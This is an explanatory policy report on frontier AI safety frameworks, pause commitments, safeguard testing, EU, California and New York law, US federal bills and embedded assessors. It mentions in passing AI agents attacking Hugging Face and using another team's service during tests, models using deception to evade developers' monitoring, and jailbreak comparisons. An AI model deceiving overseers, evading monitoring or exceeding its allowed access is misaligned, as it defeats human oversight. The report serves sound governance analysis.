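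The institute isn't a neutral observer. In November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement against the company that its index had ranked first. The ranking and the statement are consistent if even the best company is doing badly. Outside experts gave the grades, but they also chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The evidence behind the grades also predates the attack on Hugging Face in July.

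The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, published in February 2026, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

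Anthropic's current policy commits it to a delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

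Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances but doesn't commit to doing so.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its earlier plan had depended on governments and other companies also responding when a model crossed a threshold. It had hoped the evidence would persuade them, but the evidence was ambiguous and governments moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards, including security against the most capable states, also seemed impossible for one company to build. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose. It also argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

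Critics object that a company most needs a firm promise when its rivals are racing, because that is when it has the most reason to continue. If each company waits for the others, none will stop. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the industry's retreat as a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of an industry-wide pause. The institute points out that neither has offered to go first or said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

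According to Stelling and colleagues, the previous version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had similar dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 made that exception the general approach, so it was less of a break than it may appear.

Anthropic's reasoning holds only if the world is safer with the company at the frontier, which depends on its safeguards being better than its rivals'. Its policy includes a partial check. If danger from competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's Risk Report must discuss how its safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

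Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. This threshold covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones.

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a pause. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its Risk Reports. Its promise to delay while in the lead could still apply, but Anthropic would need clear evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a promise applies.

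### When safety depends on the safeguards

Until about 2025, a developer could often argue that its model was too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic says it can no longer make a strong case for this, because its models pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build such a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

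Critics call safeguards like these "load-bearing" because the argument for releasing the model would fail without them. These critics object that companies publish much better evidence for some of these safeguards than for others.

Recent system cards partly support this criticism. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives refusal rates and the results of attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and SecureBio published its tests of separate layers of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. OpenAI calls customer vetting the primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but that model's card reports no test of it. Anthropic has published detailed figures for the classifiers it tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those figures don't show how well the safeguards on its newer Fable models work.

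Commitments are more uneven across the industry. Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its framework to security and names its encryption standards. In its framework, xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for this. The safeguards seem to differ too, since FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

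A company can make its reliance on safeguards easier to examine by setting out its whole argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its case about misaligned AI on eight claims. Several are about the models themselves, including that they probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Two are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers prevention "likely" for some kinds of misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for the most pervasive kind. This shows readers how much of the case depends on monitoring and where it is weakest.

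Outside assessors may reduce the imbalance. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is an improvement, since SaferAI had found in 2025 that the frameworks largely lacked independent oversight, but OpenAI could end a pilot more easily than it could drop a commitment in its framework.

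### Is flexible wording justified?

Companies defend flexible promises partly on the grounds that AI changes so fast. Anthropic's early policy fixed details of its testing method, such as the share of computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and required comprehensive tests every three months. In 2024 it relaxed these rules because it had found that specific methods could become outdated and that the schedule led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. This is a good argument against fixing the method but a weaker one against fixing the result, since Anthropic met its goal for finding jailbreaks without specifying in advance how it would do so.

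The need for secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a safeguard's performance target. Publishing the details of a classifier or a security system could help attackers, but knowing that a safeguard must withstand 200 hours of expert attack would hardly help anyone defeat it.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which could be a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR was still able to publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so a company can protect sensitive details without making its promises vague.

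The lack of agreed science is the most convincing defence. Even when a threshold includes a number, it may be unclear whether a model has crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two in its threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

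The number still helped, because it showed how close the decision was. Nobody could have done the same calculation for a promise to act if AI sped up research "significantly".

A company also doesn't need better science to say who will decide and what it will do if the evidence is unclear, so vague wording is hardest to defend in these parts of a framework. But a company can change even a precisely worded promise if it is voluntary. Anthropic's promise to pause was fairly firm by industry standards, and the company withdrew it before its models reached the higher levels, where keeping it would have required the largest sacrifice.

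## What the law requires and who checks

A law can stop a company from withdrawing a safety promise once the promise becomes expensive, but how much that helps depends on what the law requires. It might only require a company to publish a safety framework, in which case a company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them honestly. It might also require the company to follow its framework. A stricter law would set a level of protection that every company has to reach.

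Most lawmakers have not set a required level of safety. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed relied more on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on getting companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### Three laws compared

| Question | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
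|---|---|---|---|
| Must a framework exist? | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the law set a level of protection? | Partly: companies must reduce serious risks, but each writes its own criteria for acceptable risk | No | No |
| Who enforces it? | The European Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office |
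| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU comes closest to setting a required level of safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

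Signatories to the code commit to writing and carrying out a "state-of-the-art" framework that must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four dangers, including harmful manipulation. The company seems to have added this danger back because of the code.

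Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It must also send the Commission its framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission might have had no authority over it.

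SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but a model trained more efficiently could fall below it and be just as dangerous. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards and protect their models' weights, but each company decides what its thresholds and safeguards are.

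The duty to comply gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. If a company promises that its classifier will withstand 200 hours of expert attack and a red team breaks it in 150, the state could fine the company for breaking its promise. If another company promises "robust" safeguards and an expert gets past them in ten minutes, the attorney general would have a harder case, even though those safeguards are much weaker. The wording was already vague; no framework scored above 34 percent in the review by Stelling and colleagues.

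The state laws' definitions also leave gaps. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a model helped criminals commit a thousand unrelated frauds costing $2 million each, the harm would not count. Most incidents that companies must report involve actual harm, such as death or injury, but one exception is a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Since nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, a company's duty to report something similar could depend largely on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception.

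The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have set a required level of protection, though a loosely worded one. Lawmakers dropped this ban in amendments agreed with the governor, which brought the law close to SB 53. The final law still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

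A framework can cover all the expected topics and still offer little protection. METR (2025) published a framework template based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### Federal control without a statute

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the government has still intervened to restrict or delay models. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Executive Order 14409 set up a classified government assessment of models' cyber abilities, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework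 for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

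Keeping some cyber tests secret makes sense because the details could help attackers, but keeping the required level of protection secret is harder to justify. Developers can't plan to meet a standard they haven't seen. And if the government approves one company's model and delays another's, outsiders can't tell whether the delayed model had weaker safeguards or the government treated its developer unfairly.

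### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What the model has to meet | How the government could stop it |
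|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | It could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The conditions for a licence | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

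Only the SAFE AI Act clearly sets a level of protection. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, so the Act would cover research models like the one in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face in that case. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

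Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess the "adequacy" of a developer's framework and safeguards for achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is the right question, and few other legal texts address it. The weakness is that the revised bill still has no binding safety standards, so verifiers would decide what is acceptable. Two verifiers could examine the same classifier and disagree, and developers who could choose between them would have a reason to pick the more lenient one.

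MONITOR's licence would be a stronger barrier only if the agency had enough staff to examine each application properly. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, under which CAISI would also act as a gatekeeper. The institute pointed out that a market of private assessors would have to be built from scratch. It said government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers.

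None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In return for federal oversight, companies would have had a single national rule. Advocacy groups including ARI, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute opposed such a trade in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026).

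The bills are unlikely to change much soon. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, and they aim to prevent AI's worst harms (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until September 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but the standards and evaluators that would show when an order was needed would not yet be in place.

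### Hazard levels like those for laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes setting the level of protection first. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test these levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The paper names no author, so readers can't tell who would benefit from its recommendations.

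Nuclear sites and biological laboratories are the models for matching AI safeguards to the level of danger. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. Biologists use four biosafety levels. At the highest, which covers work with Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle samples in sealed cabinets. A laboratory can't decide for itself to relax these precautions on the grounds that a rival uses weaker ones.

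An AI scale could work the same way. For instance, one level could cover models that can help beginners make a known biological weapon. The developer of such a model would have to show that its classifiers withstood a set number of hours of expert attack, and that its security could stop a criminal group from stealing the weights. The November proposal leaves those details to the agencies.

Regulators could enforce fixed levels, and courts could use them to judge negligence. Fixed levels would also make it harder to move a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic was able to reword its own higher biological threshold in May 2026, which it could not have done with a federal one. And if every developer had to meet the same level, a careful company would lose less by meeting it. That answers part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause, though not the part about foreign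 competitors.

The main objection is that AI is harder to measure. Staff at a nuclear site can weigh its material, and laboratory staff know which viruses are in their freezers. A developer has to infer a model's abilities from tests, and experts can disagree about the results. The comparison with laboratories also works better for some safeguards than for others. Securing model weights is much like keeping a pathogen inside a building, as biosafety rules require. But AI companies, unlike laboratories, want millions of people to use what they are safeguarding.

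Fixed levels could also go out of date. In its blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI argues for institutions that can learn, experiment and update standards over time. OpenAI might have to meet those standards, so it has an interest in keeping them flexible, but the concern is real. For example, a rule written in 2025 that required separate input and output classifiers might have discouraged Anthropic from switching to a probe that needed far less computing.

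Agencies could avoid much of this problem by specifying how well a safeguard must work, letting developers decide how to meet that requirement, and raising it when attackers improve. ARI (2026) proposes something similar in its August plan, under which the government would set binding standards and revise them in cycles, using industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent expertise. The agencies would also need separate levels for each danger, because a model could be excellent at hacking and poor at biology.

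### What an outside assessor needs to see

Someone still has to check that the safeguards at a given level work. The November proposal would put federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee weapons production inside contractors' factories. The examiners would focus on national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

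An assessor with only a customer's account can test what the public version refuses, but needs more access to find a weak layer of safeguards. SecureBio, for example, tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off. Some safeguards can't be tested from outside. To judge whether a company would notice its own agents misbehaving, an assessor has to know which systems the company monitors, who receives the alerts and what happened after the last alert.

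METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report with access to unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Having all three helps, because documents can be out of date and employees may not know about a problem. But Anthropic still chose much of what METR saw. An assessor who works inside the company can follow up an odd remark or look through a log that nobody thought to hand over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, September 2026) argues that embedded work can allow deeper and more flexible assessments of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

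Access can also make an assessor less independent. An assessor who spends months among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, or worry about losing access after a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The standard is voluntary, so an assessor can cite it in negotiations but can't make a company accept it.

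A similar problem arises if developers choose and pay their verifiers, because a verifier that often finds safeguards inadequate may lose customers. ARI would therefore start with government examiners and bring in private ones only once a robust market exists that "can resist capture". Donors can also fund verifiers. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one company. However, donors can change their priorities, and few assessors could raise that much.

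Banking uses a third arrangement. The main US regulator of national banks is funded largely by fees from the banks it supervises, but a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to pay because it dislikes their findings. A similar fee on AI developers could fund examiners without giving the developers control over them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessors

Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave outside assessors access before any law required it. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), and OpenAI announced its agreements in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

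| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the assessors? | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What can they see? | Much of what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Can the company stop publication? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| Can it edit the report? | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information |

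Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger for METR but weaker for the company's other evaluators, who get less access and more limited rights to publish. Broad access helps an evaluator find problems that cross departments. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents used a software service that one team ran, during tests that another team had set up. Four assessors with separate scopes could each do good work and still miss a weakness like that. But four organisations bring more kinds of expertise, and OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that several of them shared. METR works with both companies, so its blind spots could affect both.

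The right to redact could matter more than the table suggests. Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, readers had to take more of METR's conclusion on trust. A useful rule would let assessors say whether a redaction hides evidence against the company, without revealing the evidence.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Both work on site, but the law gives bank examiners the right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can only report what they find. The September letter likewise says that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

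### Who can declare a safeguard inadequate?

In Britain, nobody outside the companies has this power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that the UK lacks statutory powers to get access to models. It also listed independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop among the gaps. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most experienced testers in the world, but it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". A company can release a model even if AISI tells it that the safeguards are easy to break.

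California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one. The US federal government has been able to hold back models in practice, without a public standard or a statute written for the purpose. Outside testers still depend on companies' cooperation. OpenAI fixed the weak refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio could not have forced it to.

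The European Commission is the important exception because it can order a company to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw a model. But the code sets no common standard for safeguards such as biological classifiers. To declare a classifier inadequate, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to meet its own criteria, or persuade a court that the remaining risk was too high under the Act's general duty to reduce it. The second would be much easier to argue if governments had already agreed on how strong such a classifier should be.
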